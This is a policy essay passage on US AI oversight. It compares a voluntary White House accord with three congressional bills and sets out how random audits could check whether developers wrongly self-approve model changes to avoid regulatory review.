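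The United States relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. President Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some of the same incentives as the company's staff.

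*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | Main power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
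| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which could make a developer more careful about calling a change small. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a company that releases a new version every month would release 18 in that time.

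The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

Even if every new model needs a licence, the developer may still decide whether a model that has been fine-tuned or given new tools counts as new. The regulator would then control only the releases that the developer submits. The regulator could avoid this by writing the criteria itself, requiring a short notice of every change, and calling in any change it wanted to examine.

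### What audits would have to find

Both sides argue mostly from principle and a few notorious failures. Audits of self-approved changes, like those the NRC's advisers want for nuclear plants, could provide evidence on much of what they dispute.

Suppose auditors randomly sample 300 of the 2,000 changes a developer approved itself in a year, and judge each one without seeing the developer's reasons. If none of them needed review, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1%, or 20 changes a year. If 12 did, the best estimate is 4%, or 80 a year. The auditors should then carry out the reviews that those 12 changes missed. If any reviewer would have approved all 80 changes, the errors are mainly a paperwork problem, but a single change like the enlargement of MCAS could do enough harm to outweigh all the time saved by skipping reviews. Auditors should therefore sample a larger share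 of the changes to systems that could kill people.

The direction of a developer's errors would help auditors distinguish confusion from self-interest. Small changes far outnumber large ones, so a developer that was equally likely to misjudge either kind would request needless reviews more often than it skipped necessary ones. If auditors found 80 skipped reviews and five needless ones, the developer would be favouring the classification that avoids review. A higher error rate in the weeks before a release would also suggest self-interest.

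The auditors' judgements also need checking, so two teams could assess the same 300 changes separately. If the teams disagreed with each other as often as with the developer, the criteria would be too vague, and handing the decision to a regulator would not make it more reliable.

No sample of filed changes would have included Millstone's refuelling habit. To find something like that, auditors have to compare the system as people use it with the one the approver accepted, including its permissions, its users and the amount of work it does. If they found few errors, no bias and no important unfiled changes, developers could reasonably keep screening their own changes under continued audit. If the serious errors were concentrated in a few kinds of change, such as new base models or new permissions, a regulator could screen those and leave the rest to the developer.
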